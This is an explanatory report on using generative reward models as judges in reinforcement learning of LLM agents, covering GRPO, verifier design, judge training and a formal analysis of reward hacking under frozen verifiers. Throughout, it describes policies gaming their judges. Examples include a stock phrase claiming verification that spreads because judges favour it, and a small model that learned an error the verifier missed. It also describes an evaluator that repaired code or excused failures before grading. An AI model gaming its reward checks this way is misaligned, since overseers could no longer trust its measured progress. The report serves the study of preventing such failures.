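# Generative reward models as verifiers for LLM agents, and reward hacking when the verifier is frozen

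## Training a language-model agent on the scores of a judge

A generative reward model is a language model that judges another model's work by writing out a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". In reinforcement learning, a program converts each verdict into a number, the reward, and adjusts the weights of the model being trained so that behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more likely. Developers use such judges where no simple program can check an answer, including when they train agents, which are models that search the web, run code or operate software over many steps. A generative reward model makes mistakes, and a model trained on its scores for long enough may learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly approves.

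In this report, the policy is the model being trained, which produces the answers. The verifier is the program, learned model or person that decides during training whether a piece of work is correct.

### Agents and the training loop

On its own, a large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agentic LLM as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls the tools and handles the results. When the model writes a request such as call("search", "Einstein"), an example from *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025), the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request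 or an answer.

To answer the question "How long is the film that won Best Picture at the Academy Awards ceremony of March 1994?", an agent has to find the winner, *Schindler's List*, and then its running time, 195 minutes. Training questions can take far more steps. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, includes a search agent with three tools (a search engine, a page reader and a Python interpreter) and a limit of 100 tool calls per question. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question through all the tool calls to the final answer.

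One could train such an agent by imitation, on search sessions that people or stronger models have written out in full. But imitation rewards the model for matching the next token of a reference text, and Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out that this is only an indirect proxy for the quality of a whole response. Reinforcement learning works from a score on the finished attempt, so nobody has to write down how a good search session goes. The loop has five steps:

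1. Task: the training program draws a question from its training set.
2. Rollouts: the policy attempts the question several times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. One finds the right film, another looks up the wrong year.
3. Verdict: the verifier examines each attempt, often just the final answer next to a reference answer, and accepts or rejects it.
4. Reward: a program turns the verdict into a number, typically 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. It may add conditions of its own. *Rufus-Air*, for example, gives no positive reward to a rollout with fewer than two successful tool calls.
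5. Weight update: the training program changes the policy's weights so that the tokens of the better rollouts become more probable and those of the worse ones less so.

The loop then repeats with the updated policy. In the search stage of *Rufus-Air*, one pass covers 32 questions with 16 attempts each, so the judge must score 512 rollouts before two rounds of weight updates. People cannot grade that fast, and the volume also favours a judge model that needs little compute. *Rufus-Air* uses a 32-billion-parameter judge for training and a stronger one for the final evaluation.

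The verifier gives each rollout a numerical score and affects the policy's weights only through that score. Anything the policy learns about correctness during this training therefore comes from these scores.

### From rewards to a training signal

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the policy nearly always gets a question right, one more success is no news, whereas a success on a question it usually fails is worth reinforcing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple way to capture this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others on the same question. The result of the comparison is the group-relative advantage:

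A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the rewards of the whole group.

Suppose the policy attempts the film question four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the four differences from the mean are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each difference squared is 0.25, the average of the squares is therefore 0.25, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.5. Dividing gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the first and fourth rollouts more likely and the second and third less likely. (This follows the version in *Dr. MAS* (2026), which averages the squares over all N rollouts. Software that divides by N − 1 instead would give about ±0.87, with the same signs.)

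With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Training reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer in the group.

The basic version of *DeepSeekMath*'s method gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful rollout is reinforced as much as the search that found the answer. This misplaced credit averages out only over many rollouts. The method also clips the incentive to change a token's probability too far in a single update, and penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

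Now suppose all four rollouts earn 1. The mean is 1, so every reward's difference from it is 0, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as in the formula in *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of verifier errors, so every advantage comes out as 0. After four full search sessions, the rewards give the policy no training signal. The same happens if all four rollouts earn 0, and this report calls both cases saturation. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "reward saturation" for groups in which every rollout gets the maximum reward, but notes that the signal also vanishes when every rollout is wrong.

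*Rufus-Air* selected questions for its search agent by having the initial policy attempt each candidate eight times and keeping only those it got right one to three times. This filter suits the initial policy, but as the policy improves, it gets closer to answering the remaining questions correctly on every attempt.

A group can be saturated even when its answers differ, because saturation depends on the judge's verdicts. If a lenient judge accepts four different running times for the same film, at least three must be wrong, yet the group is as saturated as one with four correct answers.

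Dividing by the standard deviation can be a problem with learned judges, which may award partial credit, because it removes the size of the lead. *Rufus-Air* calculates that if 15 of 16 rollouts tie and one scores higher, that one gets an advantage of +3.75 whether it leads by a full point or a tenth of a point. A small fluctuation in the judge's grading then has the same effect on the update as a real solution. The recipe therefore drops the division for its search agent and uses only the difference from the mean.

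### Three kinds of verifier

Back to the film. The answer key has "195 minutes", and the agent answers "3 hours 15 minutes".

A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program. For search questions, the usual rule is exact match. The program puts the agent's answer and each accepted answer into a standard form (lower case, no punctuation), then gives 1 if the agent's string equals any of the accepted ones and 0 otherwise (*Beyond Outcome Reward*, 2025). This rule can give 0 to a correct answer that is written differently, such as "3 hours 15 minutes" instead of "195 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A programmer can add a rule for units of time, but would also need rules for currencies, abbreviations, alternative spellings of names and dates in another order. Rules suit some tasks much better,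 such as coding, where the program can run a set of tests and give a reward only if all of them pass.

A discriminative reward model is a learned verifier that outputs a number directly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes how developers build one. They add a small layer, called a linear head, to a language model to convert its internal state into a single score. They then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, or on single answers with labels. Given the question, the key and the answer "3 hours 15 minutes", a good one might return 0.93. It gives no reason for the score, which the paper lists as one of the design's weaknesses.

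A generative reward model reads the same material and writes its judgement as text. The judge prompt in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on search agents, contains the question, a list of accepted answers and the agent's answer. It tells the judge to allow different wording if the meaning is the same, and to write a rationale followed by "correct" or "incorrect". For the film, the judge might write that three hours and fifteen minutes is 195 minutes, followed by "correct". The training program uses only the verdict, which it records as a 1.

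Many systems combine a rule with a judge. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) uses a judge only when exact match fails, and instructs it to reply with only "Correct" or "Wrong" and no explanation.

Whether a one-word judge of this sort counts as generative depends on the definition. Pan and colleagues classify learned verifiers by architecture, so a model that produces its verdict through ordinary next-token prediction is generative even if it writes a single word. Huang and colleagues classify them by behaviour, and call a verifier discriminative when it outputs a direct judgement without reasoning first. The definition at the head of this section requires a verdict in generated text but not written reasoning. Because usage varies, a finding about "discriminative" verifiers in one study may not apply to those in another.

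Verifiers of any kind also differ in the information they are given. A judge with the answer key only has to compare the agent's answer with it, which is fairly easy. Without the key, a judge checking the running time of *Schindler's List*, for example, has to recall it or look it up, so its own knowledge limits what it can check.

### Errors, hacking and shift

Exact match rejected a right answer. The opposite mistake is an accepted error, or false positive, in which the verifier scores a wrong answer as correct. Suppose the agent confuses the 1994 ceremony with the films of 1994, settles on *Forrest Gump*, and answers "2 hours 22 minutes" with a tidy account of its sources. If a judge without the answer key finds this convincing, the rollout gets a score of 1. Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, given that the answer is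 wrong. A judge that accepts 6 of 100 wrong answers has a rate of 0.06.

The advantage formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is correct. If the *Forrest Gump* rollout is the only one of four that the judge accepts, it gets an advantage of +1.73, just as it would if it were the only correct one, and the update makes that line of search more likely.

Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward while performance on the intended task falls or stops improving, so a single accepted error does not qualify. Suppose the judge is slightly more likely to accept answers that end with "confirmed by three independent sources". Rollouts that happen to end this way receive higher rewards on average, so the phrase spreads, and after some weeks nearly every answer contains it. The reward has risen throughout, but the agent is no better at finding running times. Selection by reward is enough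 to produce this pattern, even if the policy has no intent to deceive, though papers often use the language of intent. *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes the policy as deceiving the reward system, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, treats reward hacking as a special case of false positives in which the agent actively exploits a weakness.

Distribution shift is a change in the tasks and answers that a verifier scores, compared with those on which its developers trained or tested it. A team might measure its judge's error rate on short answers about films, then train the policy for a month. If the policy now writes long answers with quotations and the questions are about chemistry, the measured rate may no longer apply. Pan and colleagues explain that this shift is inherent in the training, because a reward model learns from a finite set of texts while reinforcement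 learning moves the policy further and further from them. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate.

A frozen verifier keeps the same weights and instructions while the policy trains. *SCOPE* (2026), for example, uses one base model to initialize a task writer, a solver and a judge, then trains only the task writer and solver. The judge writes new grading criteria for each task, so its standards can vary between tasks even though its weights stay fixed.

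Co-training means updating the verifier and the policy in the same training run, in turn or together. The idea is at least as old as GRPO. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, includes an iterative variant in which the policy's latest outputs become new training data for the reward model, mixed with 10% of older data. Policy training then resumes with the updated reward model. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) likewise train a task writer, a solver and a judge in rotation in *J-Zero*. Their judge outputs a score, so it is discriminative.

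Co-training requires a source of training data for the verifier. In *DeepSeekMath*, a rule that checks final answers supplies the reward model's training data, so the judgement of correctness comes from outside the model. *J-Zero* has no answer key and builds pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. Retraining gives the judge new information about correctness in *DeepSeekMath*, but whether it does so in *J-Zero* depends on whether the assumption behind the pairs holds.

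### Systems that make their own tasks and scores

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people collect the questions and the answer key. Training is called self-improving, or "self-evolving" in many papers, when the system generates its own tasks, its own scores, or both.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) surveys several such designs. Absolute Zero writes its own programming tasks but checks the solutions by running code, so its scores come from outside the model. R-Zero writes mathematical questions but has no program to check the answers. According to Chu and colleagues, it treats the majority vote among the policy's own sampled answers as correct, which makes both tasks and scores internal. Self-rewarding methods use one model as both policy and judge, but their prompts derive from an existing dataset, so their tasks are partly external.

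*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a search agent without human-written questions or answers. A proposer model writes the questions, and an external search engine provides information from outside the system. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) puts a task writer, a policy and a generative reward model into a single loop.

Having a model write its own training tasks is appealing because questions and labels from people are expensive and a strong policy soon uses up the easy ones. But it also makes the verifier's job harder. In *J-Zero*, the task writer gets a higher reward when the solver's average score is lower (the reward is 1 minus that average, less a penalty for repetition), so the tasks are supposed to get harder as the solver improves. A low score can also mean that the judge misgraded a good answer, and the task writer gets the same reward either way. Such a system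 creates distribution shift by design, because the task writer produces new questions and the policy produces new kinds of answer.

Chu and colleagues argue that a frozen judge limits training because it provides no further signal once the policy satisfies every distinction the judge can draw. *The Verification Horizon* says that training may stall in this way, or that the policy may outpace its verifier and begin to collect reward for incorrect work. The second outcome is worse because a stall flattens the reward curve, while hacking looks like progress to anyone who watches only the reward.

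## How a generative reward model reaches a verdict

Developers of a generative reward model choose what it reads, what it writes and how its verdict becomes a number, and those choices affect which wrong answers it accepts.

### The prompt and the critique

The prompt contains the task and at least part of the rollout. It may also contain a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria for the task). For question answering with a reference, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the judge's operation as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r is the reference answer, c is the candidate answer and v is the verdict.

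Developers differ over how much of the rollout the judge should see. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, show it only the last line of the response, next to the reference, and ask for a one-word verdict. Their prompt tells the judge to answer "No" whenever the solution is unclear or incomplete. Judging only the last line takes little compute, but the judge cannot tell a lucky guess from a sound derivation. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, give their judge a coding agent's whole session, which can be up to 64,000 tokens long.

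The judge may write a critique before its verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024), an early paper on the method, gives an example in which two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the pair at $8. A discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier worked through the steps, recalculated the price as $16 and answered "No", for a score of 0.0015. The example was chosen to illustrate the benefit, so it is weak evidence of how often a critique helps.

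A critique can also mislead. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions with two off-the-shelf judges, and varied the order of critique and verdict. The policies did best in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict first. A language model generates text in order, so a critique written after the verdict cannot influence it. The advantage was clearest with the weaker, 3-billion-parameter judge, and Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a bad critique can lead such a judge to a bad verdict. The 2024 verifier had been trained to write critiques, which may be why it gained more from writing them first.

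### From verdict to number

The simplest conversion gives 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", but this discards how close the decision was. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues take the probability of "Yes" as the score:

score = P("Yes" | task, answer, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?")

If the judge writes a critique first, the critique becomes part of the text on which this probability depends. The judge picks its words partly at random, so a second critique may catch an error that the first one missed. The authors therefore have the judge write K critiques and average the results:

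score = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K) / K

Here P₁ is the probability of "Yes" after the first critique, and so on. The paper uses K = 32 and calls the method majority voting, although it averages probabilities rather than counting votes.

Suppose a judge with no answer key writes four critiques of the answer "2 hours 22 minutes", given by the agent that mistook *Forrest Gump* for the Best Picture winner of March 1994. In three critiques, the judge notes that *Forrest Gump* won a year later, and the probability of "Yes" is then 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. In the fourth, it assumes the film is right and checks only the running time, and the probability is 0.91. The average is 0.27, so with a threshold of 0.5 the answer gets a reward of 0. If these four critiques are typical, a judge that wrote only one would accept the answer about one time in four.

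Averaging helps only with mistakes that vary from one critique to the next. If the judge has wrongly learned that *Forrest Gump* won in March 1994, all four critiques will probably repeat the error, and the average will be just as wrong.

A training program can also skip the threshold and use 0.27 itself as a "soft" reward. Su and colleagues compared soft and binary rewards from the same 7-billion-parameter judge. With REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, the soft reward gave 31.2% accuracy on questions from many subjects, compared with 27.3% for the binary reward. Accuracy on mathematics was nearly equal. With a variant of REINFORCE, the soft reward had no advantage on either set of questions.

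Soft rewards can also hide saturation without solving it. Suppose the judge accepts all four rollouts in a group, with scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94. With binary rewards, all four get 1, so the group is saturated. With soft rewards, the mean is 0.955 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so group-relative policy optimization produces advantages of about +1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and −1.34. If the answers are equally good, the policy is learning from noise in the judge's confidence.

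Some judges give a rating instead of a yes or no. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for a score on a 20-level scale and take the expected value over all levels. Suppose the judge puts 45% of its probability on a score of 14, 50% on 15 and 5% on 16 for one rollout, and 5%, 50% and 45% for another. A judge that reports its most probable score gives both a 15. The expected values are 14.6 and 15.4, so the second rollout ranks higher. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, ordinary judges tied on 27% of comparisons. As the number of score levels in the calculation rose from 1 to 20, the share of pairs in which the correct rollout scored higher rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging over repeated judgements and over several criteria added a few more points. The tests used 200 sampled rollouts, which is a small sample for differences of this size.

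With a rubric, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and these verdicts must be combined into one reward. In Zhang, Li and colleagues, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of all positive weights. Suppose a report on the film earns 3 points for naming it, 5 for the running time and 2 for a source, and loses 2 for an invented quotation. A report with the right film, the wrong running time, a source and an invented quotation gets (3 + 2 − 2) / 10 = 0.3.

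### Training the judge

Developers can prompt an existing language model to act as a judge, or train one for the job. Training usually starts with supervised learning, in which the verifier imitates examples, each with a task, an answer, a critique and the right verdict.

Good critiques are hard to obtain. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write them for grade-school mathematics problems, showing it a reference solution to each problem. They then discarded the critiques that ended in the wrong verdict, a filter that was not enough by itself because a model that guesses is right half the time. They left the reference solutions out of the verifier's training examples, so it learned to judge without them. Using the finished 9-billion-parameter verifier to pick the best of several Gemini 1.0 Pro solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. A version that answered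 "Yes" or "No" without a critique did about as well as a discriminative verifier, or slightly better, so much of the gain seems to have come from the critiques.

Reinforcement learning can follow supervised training, with the verifier as the policy. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the set-up. Each example has a question, a candidate solution and a label that records whether the solution matches the known answer. The verifier judges the solution, and a fixed rule rewards it for agreeing with the label. A person or program has to supply the labels, but nobody has to write example critiques.

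Hu and Chong used both stages to train a 30-billion-parameter verifier that judges coding sessions. For the first stage, a stronger model compared a successful and a failed session on the same software issue and explained what made the difference. This produced critiques for 10,390 sessions. The second stage used over 100,000 sessions without critiques, balanced between successes and failures. The verifier received a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the result of the unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as intended) and −1 otherwise. Accuracy on new issues rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second.

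About 66% of the test sessions were successes, so a judge that accepted every session would have scored about 66%, which is the baseline for these percentages. The original model came close to accepting everything, recognising 51 of 14,704 failed sessions. The final model recognised 64% of the failed sessions and accepted the other 36%. Every session came from a single coding model in a single harness. Hu and Chong leave training a policy on the verifier's scores to future work.

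A reward for the verdict alone doesn't check the critique, and a verifier can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which deals with mathematical proofs, uses a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade each of the verifier's analyses against an expert's judgement, and this grade becomes the reward. The finished system judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight passes do. It reached an F1 score of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of right items that get flagged.)

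The eight-pass rule is much stricter than an average. If each pass misses a flaw half the time, and the passes err independently, all eight miss it in only 0.4% of cases. But if each pass wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, only 66% of sound proofs are accepted. Passes of the same model probably share many mistakes, so in practice the rule should miss more flaws and reject fewer sound proofs than these figures suggest.

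### Judging with and without a reference answer

Su and colleagues argue that judging a response without a reference answer is as hard as finding its first mistake. When given expert-written references, their 72-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for college-level questions in other subjects. However, both judges are language models and may accept the same wrong answer.

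A 7-billion-parameter judge was then trained on the large judge's verdicts on 160,000 responses from a policy in the middle of training. In one comparison, policies trained with a rule-based reward reached 58.5% on mathematics, compared with 61.6% with the large judge and 63.0% with the small one. The gap widened with longer training. At 100,000 questions, the rule-based policy had fallen to 51.7%, while the policy trained with the small judge reached 65.0%.

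Two features of the experiment favour the learned judges. The rule checked whether the reference appeared in the answer, and the references averaged between 34 and 54 words, so few correct answers would contain them word for word. The final evaluation also used the large judge, whose verdicts had trained the small one. A policy that had learned to satisfy either judge would do well on this test even if it had not improved at mathematics.

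Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether a reference answer helps models judge responses as people do. They had 11 open models choose the better of two responses in five datasets, most of which test how well a response follows instructions. The models agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference, and 79.1% when given one with instructions on what to use it for, such as checking facts and spotting irrelevant additions. Simply adding the reference to an existing prompt gave only 74.0% or 74.8% agreement. GPT-4o wrote the references for most of the datasets.

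Without an outside reference, a judge can first answer the question itself and grade against that answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps when the judge's own answer is right. When that answer is wrong, the judge marks down correct work that disagrees with it. In the film example, a judge that first settles on *Forrest Gump* would reject "195 minutes" and accept "2 hours 22 minutes".

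### Judges that use tools

An agentic verifier is a judge that uses its own tools over several steps before giving a verdict, so it can look up facts missing from its memory. The one in *AgentV-RL* (2026) runs Python to check code and searches the web to check answers to questions that combine several facts. It does not see the correct answer, so for the film it would have to search for the 1994 winner, much as the policy did. It can repeat the policy's mistake, for example if both find the same misleading page.

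*The Verification Horizon* gives the most detailed account of such a verifier, an evaluator for long coding tasks. In these tasks an agent writes a complete software project from a description, and testing every feature would take hundreds of human-written tests. The evaluator turns the description into a checklist, then inspects the project and checks each item. It reports the share of items that pass and an overall score.

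The Qwen Team tested the evaluator on 104 tasks that already had unit tests, each with up to four projects written by different models. They treated the unit-test scores as approximate ground truth. Their main measure, best-of-N accuracy, is the share of tasks on which the evaluator gave its top score to the project with the best unit-test result. Choosing randomly among four projects would get about 25%.

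The first version of the evaluator had the following faults, and the team revised the prompt to deal with them one at a time:

- No execution: it often read the code without running it, and passed code that merely looked right.
- No end-to-end check: it tested single functions and missed projects that failed to start because of, say, a broken import.
- Role confusion: it sometimes repaired the code before grading it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or made excuses for failures.
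- Context overload: it read so much of the project that it lost track of the parts that mattered.

| Prompt version | Fault addressed | Best-of-N accuracy | Average regret | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | No execution | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 |
| v2 | No end-to-end check | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| v3 | Role confusion | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| v4 | Context overload | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 |
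| v5 | None (more detailed rules) | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 |

Kendall's τ measures how well the evaluator's ranking of the projects matches the ranking by unit tests, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Regret is the difference in unit-test score between the best project and the one the evaluator picked. From v1 to v4 the evaluator found the best project more often, but regret hardly changed, so its wrong picks must have fallen further below the best project on average. In v5 the team added long lists of forbidden commands and further procedures, and most measures got worse. The team concluded that the model could no longer follow all the instructions coherently.

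The team also compared candidate evaluator models using the v4 prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.4%, Qwen 3.7 Plus 67.3%, Qwen 3.6 Plus 62.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. The results in the table above, where the same prompt scored 67.4%, appear to come from Qwen 3.6 Plus. If so, two runs of the same configuration differed by almost five points, about half the improvement from v1 to v4. The steady rise in τ is better evidence than that improvement that the revisions helped.

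The best evaluator also depends on the use. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the worst at picking winners, yet among projects scored 8 or higher, its picks had a slightly better average unit-test result than those of Qwen 3.7 Plus (0.611 against 0.595). That matters for filtering training data, which aims to keep bad examples out. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable ranking and scores that differ. The team tried only filtering, and a model trained on 9,139 evaluator-approved examples scored 23.5 on their benchmark, against 21.6 with the same number of random examples.

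### Accuracy on a fixed test set

A test set has a fixed mix of right and wrong answers, but in training the mix depends on the policy. Hu and Chong's verifier accepts 85% of successful coding sessions and 36% of failed ones. On their test set, 82% of the sessions it accepts are successes. If a policy succeeds in only 20 of 100 attempts and the same rates apply, the verifier accepts 17 successes and about 29 failures, so most of the positive rewards go to failed work.

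The rates may also change as the policy's answers change. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of answers that contain only a claim to have been checked, and one test answer in 1,000 is like this. This weakness lowers the judge's test accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But if training leads the policy to answer this way nearly every time, the judge will be wrong about most of its answers.

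Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with a small mathematics policy in which they had planted some empty answer patterns. Six of their judges had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong answers) between 0.93 and 0.99 on the policy's own answers, yet policies still learned to exploit several of these judges. Accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, but that comparison covered only four judges, so it is not a reason to prefer an inaccurate one.

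Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a judge can distinguish between answers in the same group. The stronger of the two judges in Zhang, Li and colleagues was less accurate when it rated answers from 0 to 10 than when it gave true-or-false verdicts, but training on the ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings produced fewer ties, which probably explains part of the difference.

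Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used copies of a creative-writing judge, saved at different stages of its training, to train policies. They evaluated the policies with a larger judge from the same family, which they had trained on Reddit votes to answer without reasoning first. By that measure, a copy with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate at every model size than judges that only answered, but the answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. When a different model compared some of the resulting stories, it chose those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to settle which kind of judge makes the better reward.

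## Why reward can rise while correctness falls

A training update that raises the average reward can make the policy less accurate, even when the verifier accepts every correct answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which this happens with a frozen verifier. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides each reward. The analysis covers any verifier that gives a yes-or-no verdict, so it applies to a frozen generative reward model and to a set of tests.

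### Acceptance and the hacked share

Moya and colleagues divide all possible answers into correct answers, accepted errors (which they call hacks) and rejected answers. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so every rejected answer is wrong. Because the verifier and the facts are fixed, no answer moves from one group to another. Training changes only how often the policy produces each kind.

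The acceptance p is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. It equals the average reward if accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0. The hacked share q is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts 80 of 100 answers, and 20 of those are wrong, then p = 0.8 and q = 0.25. Correctness, the probability that the policy gives a correct answer, is p(1 − q), or 0.6 here.

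Reward depends only on p, so a policy that swaps a correct answer for an accepted error loses nothing. Correctness depends on both quantities. With p′ and q′ for their rates of change during training:

rate of change of correctness = (1 − q)p′ − pq′

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. The second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong. Correctness falls when the loss exceeds the gain:

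pq′ > (1 − q)p′

Moya and colleagues model training as a smooth climb in the direction that raises the reward fastest, so in their model the reward never falls. They prove that reward rises and correctness falls between some earlier policy and a later one if and only if this inequality holds at some moment in the run. Correctness can still improve while the hacked share grows, if acceptance rises fast enough.

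### A worked example

Suppose a judge has no answer key and is more likely to accept well-documented answers. A search agent initially gives a correct answer with probability 0.30, an error that the judge accepts with probability 0.02, and an answer that the judge rejects with probability 0.68. Training adjusts a single parameter, t, which controls how much documentation the agent writes. Correct answers tend to come with some documentation, accepted errors with twice as much, and rejected answers with none.

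Raising t from zero multiplies the weight of correct answers by e^t and the weight of accepted errors by e^(2t), and leaves the weight of rejected answers alone. At t = 1, the weights are 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82, 0.02 × 7.39 = 0.15, and 0.68, for a total of about 1.64. Dividing by the total gives a correctness of 0.50 and a reward of 0.59. The same calculation for other values of t gives these rounded figures:

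| t | Reward (p) | Correctness | Accepted errors | Hacked share (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Reward rises with t, so training keeps increasing t. Correctness peaks at 0.56 when t is about 1.8, then falls below its starting value. The peak comes when accepted errors become as common as rejected answers. Until then, correct answers gain more from the decline of rejected answers than they lose to accepted errors.

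The inequality gives the same result. At t = 1, a small increase in t adds to correctness at a rate of 0.24 through higher acceptance and subtracts 0.08 through the growing hacked share. At t = 3, the gain is only 0.03, because the judge already accepts 95% of answers, and the loss is 0.23.

The judge would have seemed reliable if tested on the initial policy's answers. It accepts fewer than 3% of the wrong answers (0.02 out of 0.70), and 94% of the answers it accepts are right.

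### Hack bias and leakage

To explain what makes the hacked share grow, Moya and colleagues use its log odds, z = log(q / (1 − q)), which rise whenever q rises. They also give each group of answers a direction in the space of the policy's parameters, namely the direction in which the logarithm of the group's probability increases fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct answers, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected answers. The rate of change of the log odds is then:

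z′ = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two directions roughly agree and negative when they roughly oppose. The double bars mean the length of a direction. The hacked share grows exactly when the sum in square brackets is positive.

The second term in the brackets is the hack bias, which is never negative. Accepted errors earn reward, so they pull the update towards themselves in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. The bias creates a feedback loop, since a larger q strengthens it as long as the directions stay the same.

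The first term is the correctness-to-hack leakage. The direction s_G − s_N makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones, which is what the developers want. The direction s_H − s_G favours accepted errors over correct answers. If the two directions align, training the policy to favour correct answers over rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely relative to correct answers. Documentation has this effect in the example because correct answers contain more of it than rejected ones, and accepted errors contain even more.

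With the single parameter t, both differences equal 1, so the leakage is 1 throughout and the hack bias equals q, which rises from 0.06 at the start to 0.78 at t = 4. Leakage accounts for nearly all of the early growth, when accepted errors are too rare to contribute much.

Leakage can also be negative. Moya and colleagues give the example of a softmax policy with one separate parameter for each response. (A softmax turns parameters into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.) No trait links the responses, so the policy can make one more likely without favouring another like it. The rate of change becomes:

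z′ = (1 − p) × (probability of the accepted error − probability of the correct answer)

With the same starting probabilities as before, this is 0.68 × (0.02 − 0.30) = −0.19. The rare accepted error loses share because the policy produces the correct answer 15 times as often, so training reinforces the correct answer 15 times as strongly. In this policy the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the accepted error gains share only if it already makes up more than half of the accepted answers. If training follows the exact gradient until the reward reaches 0.99, correctness rises to about 0.985. In the documentation example, the same starting probabilities and verdicts led to the same reward but a correctness of 0.21.

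A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, but the equation doesn't determine whether the leakage in a given model is positive. Moya and colleagues ran simulations with a small policy whose starting mix of answers they could set. With an initial hacked share of 0.1, correctness and reward both improved. With 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and with 0.5 it fell throughout the recorded period.

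Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of group-relative policy optimization, it accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were fully correct. The researchers had made the error easy to find, because every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, and 30% of the earlier training examples had demonstrated the error. The result therefore confirms that the mechanism can operate in a language model, but does not indicate how often this happens.

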